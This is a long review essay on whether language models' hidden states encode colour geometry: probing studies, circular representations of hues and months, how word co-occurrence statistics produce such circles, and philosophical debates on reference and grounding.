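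Some of the conflict disappears because congruence depends on how the colour words are arranged within each language, while Martins and Dunn measured where each language lies. If a model shifted every Spanish colour word by the same amount in the same direction, the Spanish words would be distinguishable from the English ones, but the straight-line distances among the Spanish words would not change. A model can therefore have highly congruent colours and perfectly separable languages at the same layer.

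Loyola and colleagues conclude from the two results that models learn a colour geometry that languages share but that is not perceptual. They take this as a limit on the hypothesis that models converge on a shared picture of the world. The conclusion may be right, but the contrast between a congruence of 0.6 and an alignment of 0.2 is poor evidence for it. Congruence compares two tables of long hidden states, whereas alignment compares hidden states with CIELAB's three coordinates, so the chance level is probably higher for congruence. For two unrelated tables with 2,048 random numbers for each of 122 items, the approximation above gives a score of 0.94. The chance level for real hidden states will be much lower, but without scores for shuffled data, nobody can say how much of the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 comes from the difference in chance levels.

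### Does a better match make colour tasks easier?

To test whether the geometry matters, Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on six colour tasks. The warm/cool probe had to sort descriptions by whether the colour's hue lay in the red-to-yellow range or on the opposite side of the wheel. It reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B, 95.0% at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B and 90.8% at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. For English descriptions under mean pooling, alignment peaks at layer 0 in all three models, although Loyola and colleagues write that Mistral's alignment peaks at exactly its best layer for the warm/cool task.

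The task also doesn't require the model to represent colours as a wheel. A probe that has learned to treat "red" and "orange" as warm and "blue" as cool can classify most plain descriptions, however far apart those words are in the model's representation. High accuracy therefore shows only that warmth can be decoded.

The evidence for a link between alignment and accuracy is a correlation of 0.70 across layers, for Llama-3.1-8B on the invented names (p = 0.035). For a correlation of that size, this p-value implies that only about nine of the model's 33 layers, including the lookup, were used. It is also one of 120 correlations, covering four measures, five tasks and six combinations of model and dataset. Fifteen of them (12.5%) were significant, where chance alone would produce about six. The average size of the correlations was 0.38. If the others also used nine layers, unrelated quantities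 would average about 0.29, and more than that because neighbouring layers resemble each other. There may be a link, but these results are weak evidence that alignment predicts what a model can do.

### Hex codes and the last token

Singh and Chopra studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B using prompts that named no colours. The prompts had the form "The description of the color given as #9B081A". The final string is a hex code, which programmers use to specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Here the amounts are 155, 8 and 26, which make a dark red. The models continued such prompts with fitting descriptions, including "maroon".

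From each layer Singh and Chopra took the hidden state of the last token only. That is a natural choice for models of this type, in which each position receives information only from earlier positions, so that the last one alone has access to the whole prompt. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of colours, which depends on the directions of the two states and not on their lengths. Multidimensional scaling then turned the distances into a flat map. This method starts from a table of distances and looks for positions yᵢ on the map that reproduce them as well as possible, by minimising

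Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

over all pairs. They scored each layer in two ways. One was the rank correlation between the model's distance table and a table of human judgments. The other, Procrustes analysis, rotates or mirrors the model's map until it fits the human map as closely as possible and scores the remaining error.

The human judgments of colour, pitch and taste come from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). The colour data are similarity ratings for 14 colours, each defined by a single wavelength of light. These colours differ mainly in hue, and people's ratings place them around a wheel. They are therefore a simpler target for a model than thousands of colours that also vary in lightness and chroma.

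At the best layer, the model's map of the colours was a clear ring, much like the human one. In the two Llama models and Gemma-7B, both scores rose through the early layers, peaked in the early-middle ones and then fell. Qwen-3-4B's scores followed the same pattern, but rose again briefly in the deeper layers before the final drop. Singh and Chopra plot these scores without listing them, so the shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their heights.

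The rise at the start is less informative than it looks, because at layer 0 the last token's state depends on that token alone. For a hex code, this token is only a fragment of the code, perhaps a single digit. If a model represents the colour, the match has to improve once attention has brought the other digits to the last position. Singh and Chopra therefore could not have found a peak at layer 0, whereas Loyola and colleagues could, because their averages included the colour word from the beginning.

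A hex code also contains far more information about a colour than a word does. Colours with similar amounts of red, green and blue usually look similar, so a model could produce a fair part of the human arrangement by comparing numbers. The ring would be stronger evidence of colour knowledge if it matched human judgments better than the distances between the red, green and blue values do, but Singh and Chopra don't make that comparison. Still, the ring shows that the model combines digits spread over several tokens into one state, with similar colours close together.

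### Pitch, taste and emotion

Singh and Chopra applied the same method to other domains and found curves of different shapes. Taste peaked earliest, followed by pitch, colour and emotion. They suggest that simpler structures appear sooner, but differences between the prompts could produce some of this pattern.

For pitch, every prompt ended in a frequency such as "261.63 Hz". The last token was the same for all tones, so their states at layer 0 were identical. In the middle layers, the tones lined up along a smooth arc from low to high, which became distorted in deeper layers. A model that merely ordered the numbers would also produce an arc. People, however, hear notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as similar, which number order doesn't capture. Marjieh and colleagues found this pattern in similarity ratings written by GPT models, which mapped onto a spiral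 with one turn per octave. Finding that spiral in hidden states would be better evidence than the arc that a model represents pitch.

The taste data cover only ten flavours, including salt, sugar, quinine and mixtures such as quinine-sugar. The maps fitted the human map well under Procrustes analysis, but the rank correlations were low, the curves were noisy and the match decayed quickly. The low correlations are consistent with Marjieh and colleagues' earlier results from models' answers, where the best correlation with human data was 0.54 for taste, compared with 0.89 for colour and 0.92 for pitch. The good fit of the maps is weaker evidence because the method picks the most favourable rotation, so even two unrelated maps of ten points, scaled to the same size, would score about 0.4 on average. Also, "quinine-sugar" shares a word with each of its ingredients, which could draw it towards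 both without any knowledge of taste.

For emotion, the match with a human standard based on ratings of English words for pleasantness, agitation and sense of control was strong at its peak and stayed fairly stable through the later layers, whereas the match for colour faded. Late layers therefore don't always discard this kind of structure. The emotion prompt, "Describe the person who is feeling" followed by the emotion, ends with the emotion word, which could help preserve its meaning. This could be tested by ending the colour prompt with a colour word instead of a hex code.

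### Pooling changes the answer

Loyola and colleagues also tried last-token pooling, which Singh and Chopra rely on, and found it unstable. Switching from averaging to the last token lowered the peak score from 0.223 to 0.038 for Mistral-7B and from 0.204 to 0.030 for Gemma-2-2B, but raised it from 0.211 to 0.237 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.195 to 0.234 for Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that token position and prompt format have too much influence on the end of a text.

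That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and Qwen both reach their last-token peak at layer 0, before any information from other positions has arrived. In both models, the last-token state for "dark green" at that layer should be just the vector for "green". The sixfold difference there must come from the lookup tables, from how the models split rare words, or from how the experiment picked out the last token.

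The instability doesn't refute Singh and Chopra. Their prompts share a fixed frame, while the descriptions vary in length and wording. Averaging over a fixed frame would mix the colour with many tokens that are the same in every prompt. Averaging isn't always better, either. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave a model image captions and compared its states with those of a vision model for the corresponding images. Averaging over the prompt did no better than the best single tokens near its end. But a study with one kind of prompt and one kind of pooling can't show that a curve over layers is due to the model rather than the method. Running both kinds of pooling on both sets of stimuli would settle much of the disagreement between the two papers.

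### Why the match fades

One of the two explanations Loyola and colleagues offer for the decline in late layers is that the training objective doesn't reward perceptual structure. The final hidden state is used to predict the next token, and the text that follows "dark green" is often much like the text that follows "dark blue". Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, reported a similar trend in models that read from left to right, where information about earlier tokens fades from layer to layer as the prediction forms. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) adds that states in the layers nearest the output become arranged by the exact token to predict, while intermediate layers can retain more semantic structure.

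If this is right, the match should return when the next words depend on how the colour looks. Wang and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this with whole scenes. They asked a model to imagine what a caption describes, then compared its final-layer states with the vision model's. The match score was 0.410 when the states were averaged over the text the model wrote, and 0.184 when they were averaged over the prompt. The final layer can evidently hold visual structure when the model is writing about what things look like. To test this for colour, one could follow each colour name with a question about which of two other colours looks more similar to it, and measure the final layer where the model must answer.

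The other explanation is compression. Effective rank measures over how many directions a set of hidden states spreads out. In its usual form it is

ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value, a measure of how far the states extend in one direction. If three directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 3. If their shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is only about 1.1. Loyola and colleagues found that layers with a higher effective rank had higher alignment and congruence, with correlations between 0.76 and nearly 1. They infer that late layers squeeze the states into too few directions to preserve fine differences between colours.

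Part of that correlation may come from CKA itself, because its chance level rises with the number of directions in which the states vary. A layer with a higher effective rank would therefore score higher even on shuffled colours. The bias is worst in small samples, and the correlation is indeed highest for the 122 Munsell chips in all six models.

Studies also seem to disagree about where compression occurs. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found it in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, and on nearly all of 32 language tasks some intermediate layer did better than the final one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) places it at roughly 20 to 85% of a model's depth, after which it eases. These results may not conflict with those of Loyola and colleagues, who measured the spread across descriptions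 rather than across the tokens within one text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the compression to a marker at the start of the text, whose state grows enormously in the middle layers. If an average over tokens includes that marker, it can outweigh the colour words. Repeating the analysis without the marker, and with a version of CKA corrected for chance, would show whether effective rank explains anything about colour.

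The colours may also remain well arranged in a way the measure doesn't detect. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that a few "rogue" dimensions of a hidden state can dominate cosine similarity. If such dimensions grow in late layers, the distances between colours will mostly reflect them, even if the rest of the state is orderly. A simple test is to rescale every dimension to the same variance and compute the match again. If the match returned, that would mean late layers had kept the arrangement in dimensions too small to noticeably affect cosine distance.

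## The circle of hues and its source in word statistics

Hues form a circle, with no first or last, so they don't fit easily into the simplest account of how language models store concepts. According to this account, the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is one direction in the hidden state, meaning a fixed list of numbers that the model adds in, more or less strongly, whenever the concept is present. This works for "floppy ears", which a text either mentions or doesn't, and for quantities such as age, which run from low to high. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a single line and that a hidden state is a sum of relatively few representations, and dispute only the first.

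If a model gave each hue a single number, and similar hues got similar numbers, some pair of opposite hues would have to share a number. For example, red's number might be 3 higher than that of green, its opposite. If we move both hues round the colour wheel at the same pace, they swap places after half a turn, and the difference becomes −3. A difference that changes smoothly from 3 to −3 must pass through zero, and at that point two opposite hues have the same number.

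Two numbers solve the problem, because the pair (cos θ, sin θ) identifies the hue at angle θ on the wheel, and nearby hues get nearby pairs. But such a pair might be just two ordinary concepts side by side, like the a and b axes of CIELAB. Engels and colleagues therefore count a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. A ring passes this test, because a hue with a cosine of 1 must have a sine of 0. A round, bell-shaped cloud of colours centred on grey would fail it, so whether colour passes can depend on which colour words a researcher includes.

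### The precedent of days and months

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral-7B for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into recurring parts. Both models had the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. To test whether models use these circles, they asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral-7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama-3-8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

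Engels and colleagues then edited the circle while the two better models ran. They took the hidden states at the day word, reduced them to the five directions in which they varied most, and fitted a linear probe from those five numbers to a point on a circle:

circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Here d is the number of the day. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced the state with the average state over all prompts, adjusted so that the probe's output was Thursday's point. The edit erased everything else that distinguished the prompts at that position, so the circle was the only information there about the day. In early layers, the edit shifted the answer nearly as much as pasting in the whole state from a Thursday prompt. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

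The probe's success is weak evidence for a circle because the probe had only the seven days of the week to fit. Plots made without a probe are more convincing, since the two directions of greatest variation show the circle at many layers.

These edits show that the models use the circle to identify the day or month, but not that they calculate by moving round it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. The addition happens at layer 18, but at the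 position where the answer forms, no circle of months appears until layers 22 to 25. A colour wheel in a model's hidden states could likewise help the model tell colours apart without being used to compare or mix them.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the positions between neighbouring points on the circle. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's state towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle were continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they are at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues pushed a day's state halfway towards its neighbour's, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours.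 An equally large push off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved a state steadily round the ring at layer 2, and found that the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Hues, unlike days, do not come in separate kinds, and they leave colour for later work. It therefore remains open whether the model would treat a point midway between red and orange as a reddish orange or as one of the two.

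### A loop of colour names

The best-known circle of hues comes from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a text into one vector of 3,072 numbers, mainly for search and classification. Each text had the form "The color of the object is ‹colour›. What color is the object?" The colour names came from a survey by the webcomic xkcd, whose readers typed in names for colours shown on their screens. Modell and colleagues removed colours with a saturation below 0.4 or a brightness above 0.8. They also removed some outliers and names that did not obviously refer to a colour, such as those of fruits and gemstones.

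They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. They kept three components, and in that space the names form a bent loop that runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red, as on a colour wheel.

The filtering helped to produce the loop. Greys and other muted colours belong in the middle of the wheel, so removing them leaves a loop rather than a disc. A similar cut in CIELAB also leaves a thick ring. Modell and colleagues suggest that the model encodes colours as a cycle of hues rather than, for example, as amounts of red, green and blue. But vivid colours also form a loop in that system, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. The loop is better evidence against an encoding by wavelength,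 because wavelengths run along a line and no single wavelength produces purple. A later paper, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), treats colour as a cylinder or a cube, which leaves room for the colours that the filter removed.

The order round the loop is harder to attribute to the filter, since saturation and brightness do not determine hue, but some of it could come from the list of names. The survey includes compounds such as "blue green", "yellow green" and "red purple", which people form mostly from neighbouring hues. If a model placed the six basic hue words equally far apart and each compound halfway between its parts, then with one compound for each neighbouring pair, the names would form a perfect colour wheel in the first two principal components. The order of that wheel would come entirely from the people who named the colours. Repeating the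 analysis with only single-word names would show how much of the loop depends on compounds.

The prompts differ only in the colour name, so the loop formed by their largest differences is informative. But the three-dimensional picture shows only three of the 3,072 components, and Modell and colleagues found clear structure in the others as well. They think similarity between colours in the model involves much more than position on a wheel. Names that are neighbours in the picture may therefore be far apart in the full space.

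An embedding model's output also differs from a language model's hidden states. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and found that about 900 colours form a bowl-like surface, with hue running round it and lightness as the other dimension. Their prompts gave the colours as hex codes, as Singh and Chopra's did, so the numbers in the codes could have contributed to this shape too. The study that used colour names did not examine a language model's hidden states, so neither study shows how those states represent colours given by name.

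### From similarity to distance along the loop

Modell and colleagues also asked whether the loop preserves distances, so that equal steps in hue are equal steps along the curve. Their theorem starts from cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 determines the straight-line distance between them:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·cos(u, v)

They assume that the similarity of two nearby hues depends only on the distance d between them on the wheel. They write it as g(d²), where g starts at 1 for identical hues and falls as d grows. For small d, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)·d², where g′(0) is a negative number that gives the initial rate of decline. Substituting this into the formula above gives

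‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Every small step in hue thus becomes a step along the curve that is longer or shorter by the same factor. Adding up the steps gives the theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) · length along the colour wheel

If two hues 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart have a similarity of 0.98, their vectors are √0.04, or 0.2, apart, so the factor is 0.2/0.1 = 2. If the same holds all the way round, the loop is 2 × 2π, or about 12.6, long. A flat circle of vectors of length 1 can be no longer than 2π, so this loop would have to bend through further dimensions. The loop can therefore bend even when the hues are evenly spaced.

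The theorem requires the similarity of neighbouring hues to fall off at the same rate everywhere on the wheel, but it assumes nothing about hues that are far apart. Modell and colleagues tested the prediction by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. This method is fragile because a single wrong link can create a shortcut across the loop. Modell and colleagues note that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

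The correlation between distance along the curve and distance in the calendar was 0.97 for dates of the year, embedded with the same OpenAI model. For years of the twentieth century, in GPT-2's hidden states, the correlation was 0.99 after a change of scale. The paper calls even spacing only "weakly plausible" for colours.

The two high correlations are easier to reach than they look. Dates in the same month share a word, as in "1st January" and "2nd January", and that alone could place them close together. If all the dates of a month sat at a single point and the twelve months were evenly spaced, the correlation with calendar distance would be 0.97. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the months are in order, but little evidence of how the days are arranged within them.

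The years did not fit at first, because recent years lay too far apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The new scale makes sense, since people write more about the recent past, but they chose it after seeing how the first one failed.

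Changing the scale might also help with colours. Equal angles on the usual colour wheel do not look like equal steps to people, so a model that matched human perception would fail a test of even spacing by angle. Modell and colleagues do not report trying another hue scale. The evidence so far suggests that the names lie in roughly the right order, but their spacing is still an open question.

### How word counts can draw a circle

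None of this explains how a circle could arise from text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such shapes to one of the simplest facts about a text, namely how often two words occur near each other. They begin with static word vectors, where the mathematics is tractable. Their measure of association is

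M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j))

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur close together and P(i)·P(j) is what chance alone would produce. The measure is close to pointwise mutual information. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance scores 0.67, and its PMI, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. But M always stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI is minus infinity for two words that never meet.

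Karkada and others showed earlier that word2vec, a standard method for training word vectors, approximately finds the vectors whose products with one another reproduce the table M as well as their length allows. The main components of the vectors are then the main eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that M only scales by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues contribute more to the vectors.

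Now suppose that the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are on a circle. April would be as strongly associated with June as October is with December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Here is such a table for six hues, with invented strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps:

| | red | orange | yellow | green | blue | purple |
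|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| orange | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| yellow | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| blue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| purple | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table like this are waves that run round the circle a whole number of times. Take the cosine wave that goes round once, which has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 for the six hues. Multiplying red's row by these values and adding up gives

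1 + 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.2

which is 1.2 times red's own value in the wave. Orange's row gives 0.6, which is 1.2 times 0.5, and the other rows work the same way. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.2. For a wave that goes round k times, the general formula is

λ(k) = 1 + 2·0.5·cos(60°k) + 2·0.2·cos(120°k) + 0.1·cos(180°k)

This gives 2.5 for k = 0, 1.2 for k = 1, 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.3 for k = 3. The values 1.2 and 0.4 each occur twice, once for a cosine wave and once for a sine wave.

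The largest eigenvalue, 2.5, belongs to a pattern with the same value for every hue. This pattern reflects what the six words have in common, and principal component analysis removes it by subtracting their average. The pair of patterns with eigenvalue 1.2 then comes first. The cosine wave supplies one coordinate and the sine wave the other, which places the six hues evenly round a circle with a radius of √(2 × 1.2/6), or 0.63. The circle follows from the way the strengths rise and fall along each row of the table. It is not specified in the table, and the calculation uses no information about how colours look.

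A flat picture of this example shows only the first two components, which contain 2.4 of the 3.5 units of variation that remain after centring, or 69%. Opposite hues are 1.34 apart in the full space and 1.26 apart in the picture, so that distance shrinks only slightly. Neighbouring hues shrink more, from 1 apart to 0.63. Keeping only the top components therefore makes the circle look smoother, and its neighbours closer, than in the full space. The next pair of waves bends the circle out of the plane. With months, it produces a saddle shape like a Pringles crisp.

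### What the real statistics look like

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using the 25,000 most frequent words. The associations between months were close to translation symmetry and fell roughly exponentially with the time between them. As predicted, the month vectors form a circle. Karkada and colleagues had to leave out "May" when computing the components, because its vector also reflects the verb. The month names also form a circle in the language model Gemma-2-2B, and that circle includes "May" once the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

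For dates, they merged each phrase such as "January 1" into a single word before counting. The dates of a month then share no word, which removes the difficulty with the 0.97 correlation above, and the 365 dates still form the predicted loop. Years have a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open curve with waves of other lengths. The real curve matches this prediction except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about the wars, so associations there no longer depend on distance alone.

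The proof applies to static word vectors and does not cover the observed match with Gemma. But Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by another method in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 words occurred together in blocks of Wikipedia text and applied principal component analysis to the raw records for the months. The months formed a circle before any network had been trained. They also formed a circle in a small network that had to compress the 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" pointed towards their months.

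Compression seems to be part of the cause. Prieto and colleagues gave a similar network twelve artificial features with circular correlations. When the network had fewer than six numbers to store them in, it arranged them in a circle. With six to ten numbers it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. Statistics like those of the months therefore make a circle possible, but a network with enough numbers to store each feature separately doesn't have to form one.

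### Why the circle survives when months never meet

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from months being mentioned together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of associations instead. They set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and left the rest of the table, such as December's association with "ski", unchanged. They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors were close to the deleted associations.

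The missing information could be recovered from how often each month occurs with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with August. December and January therefore resemble each other because they occur with similar words, even if no text mentions both. The table has 625 million entries, and the time of year affects a great many of them. In the theory, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries, so the leading patterns hardly change. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can hold only the leading patterns, and these fill in the deleted entries. Vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also have reproduced the zeros.

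To check this explanation, Karkada and colleagues built vectors from the twelve months and just ten seasonal words, with the associations between months still set to zero. The months again came out in order, but they did not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Because they had identified seasonal words by their association with the months, it is not surprising that these words worked, but the test shows that ten are enough.

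### Whether colours fit the explanation

The measurements by Karkada and colleagues cover months, dates, years and US states, but not colours. They name the colour wheel as an example of a concept that forms a circle, and cite findings by Modell and colleagues and by Bhalla and colleagues. It is therefore a plausible extension of their results that text statistics also produce the circle of hues, and they present it as conditional on the same causes being at work.

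Colours may not behave like months. Writers mention months together mostly when events are close in time, so the association between months falls with distance. But they often mention colours together to contrast them, as with the red and green of traffic lights or Christmas decorations. If the association between opposite hues in the six-hue table were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the table would still have perfect translation symmetry. But the eigenvalue of the waves that go round once would drop from 1.2 to 0.7, and that of the waves that go round twice would rise from 0.4 to 0.9. The first two components would then give red and green the same position, and likewise orange and blue, and yellow and purple. A colour wheel therefore requires both symmetry and associations that decline steadily enough with distance.

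Other words that appear alongside colour names could still produce a circle of hues, as they did for the months. Texts about autumn leaves mention yellow, orange and red, and texts about the sea mention green and blue. If enough words occur mainly with a stretch of neighbouring hues, their effect could outweigh that of a few habitual contrasts between opposites. Abdou and colleagues found a weak match between word counts and CIELAB in their 2021 study, but this does not settle the question, because they did not look for a circle among evenly spaced hues.

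A direct test could mostly reuse the methods of Karkada and colleagues. Researchers would count how often the main hue words occur together in a large text collection, check whether the association between two words depends on the distance between their hues on the colour wheel, and predict the shape of the vectors from the counts. They would then set the associations between colour words to zero and see whether the wheel still appears. If it does, they could remove groups of other words in turn, such as those for fruit, weather or plants, to find out which ones keep the hues in order.

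## Whether relations between colours show which colour is which

A colour wheel in a model's hidden states shows how the colours are related, but it may not show which colour is which. If we erase the names of the six evenly spaced hues from the table of invented association strengths, every point on the circle has two near neighbours, two more distant ones and one opposite, at the same distances as every other point. Of the 720 ways to put the names back, 12 reproduce all the distances between colours. Six of these rotate the original circle by a multiple of 60 degrees, including zero, and the other six also mirror it.

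A language model does have the colour names, so the problem is what they refer to. Suppose each word referred to the hue two steps further round the colour wheel, so that "red" meant yellow, "orange" meant green, and so on. The distances between the words would stay the same, so no one could tell this language from English by the distances alone.

Once someone uses outside information to identify the red point, only two of the 12 labellings remain, the correct one and its mirror image. Identifying orange as well leaves only the correct one. Identifying green instead would not help, because green lies opposite red in both labellings.

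### How irregular colours break the tie

A similar problem in philosophy is the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke. *Inverted Qualia* (Byrne, 2025) describes the usual version, in which strawberries and ripe tomatoes produce the visual experiences that grass and cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa. A person with such experiences would still call tomatoes red and judge red to be closer to orange than to blue. If nothing in this person's behaviour revealed the inversion, the relations between colours would not determine what it is like to see them.

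The problem for language models is about reference, not experience, since the inverted person's word "red" does refer to red. But both arguments assume that colours can trade places without changing the relations between them, which is not quite true of real colours. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while red does not look like a mixture of any two colours. Blue still looks blue when it is darkened a lot, but yellow no longer looks yellow. Oxford University Press's *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* adds that pink is a distinct colour with special properties, whereas light green is not, so inverted people might respond oddly to pink.

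How much symmetry remains depends on the map. In RGB coordinates, the amounts of red, green and blue light that a hex code specifies, the three pure colours are equally far apart. A forum post, *inverting qualia with group theory*, analyses the six ways of rearranging the three amounts, such as swapping red with blue. None of them changes any distance in RGB. In CIELAB, the same three colours form a lopsided triangle:

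| Pair | RGB distance | CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|
| red–green | 361 | 171 |
| red–blue | 361 | 176 |
| green–blue | 361 | 259 |

Swapping red and blue would increase the distance between red and green from 171 to 259, but swapping green and blue would change two distances by only 5 units. The uneven distances can therefore show which colour is which in principle, though a small measurement error could hide some of the differences.

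If two tables list enough accurate distances between colours, the colours in one can be matched to those in the other in only one way. The match identifies the colours in one table only if someone already knows which colours the other describes. Glass beads hung in a room could have the same distances between them as a set of colours in CIELAB, and the model's table would match the beads equally well.

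### Three views of what words need

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E contains expressions and I contains the communicative intents that people use them to convey, which concern something outside language. A text supplies only the expressions, so a model trained on text has nothing from which to learn how they pair with intents, however much it reads. In the best-known illustration of this argument, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns to predict the messages and starts answering in place of one islander. It might manage small talk, but it could not pick out a coconut from several objects placed in front of it. By the same reasoning, it could repeat everything the islanders say about red and still fail to choose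 the red chip.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away when an islander needed practical advice about something new, such as how to fend off a bear with sticks. GPT-2 failed that question, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that later models often answer such questions plausibly. Those answers weaken the behavioural part of the case but do not supply the missing pairs.

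The more direct reply is that the expressions contain clues to the pairing, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. If the relations among colour words are irregular in the same way as the relations among colours, a learner could match them up. Bender and Koller considered a close parallel, programs that learn to translate between two languages without seeing a translated text. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could infer instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. They could similarly say that a successful colour match would show that text contains information about which word goes with which colour, but not that a model with no second table has made the connection.

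Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning requires a connection to things in the world. They argue that it arises from conceptual role, which is how an internal state relates to other internal states. Much of what a person understands by "red" consists of such relations: red is a colour, it is close to orange, it often signals danger and ripe tomatoes have it. People blind from birth can learn much of this through language. If meaning in people consists largely of such relations, a model whose states are similarly related has captured an important part of it. The paper concludes that finding out whether a model has done so requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because neither its architecture nor its training data can settle the question.

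Relations plausibly do suffice to fix the meaning of some words. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "and", whose meaning is fully captured by its role in reasoning. "Red" is harder because it also refers to something. Its role includes ties to tomatoes and fire, so shifting every colour word around the colour wheel would make some sentences false. If "red" meant yellow, "ripe tomatoes are red" would be false. But it would be true again if "tomato" meant lemon, and one could keep reinterpreting words until every sentence was true. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something outside the network must pick out the one that suits our world. Piantadosi and Hill's view therefore explains what people and models know about red better than it explains why "red" refers to red.

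Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of whether a model's lists of numbers refer to anything. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a representation's connection to a thing in the world, to sensory or motor states, to other words, to another speaker's understanding, or to a store of facts. Only the first, referential grounding, links representations to something other than more representations. They do not think a structural match between colour words and colours can provide it, because such matches are too easy to find.

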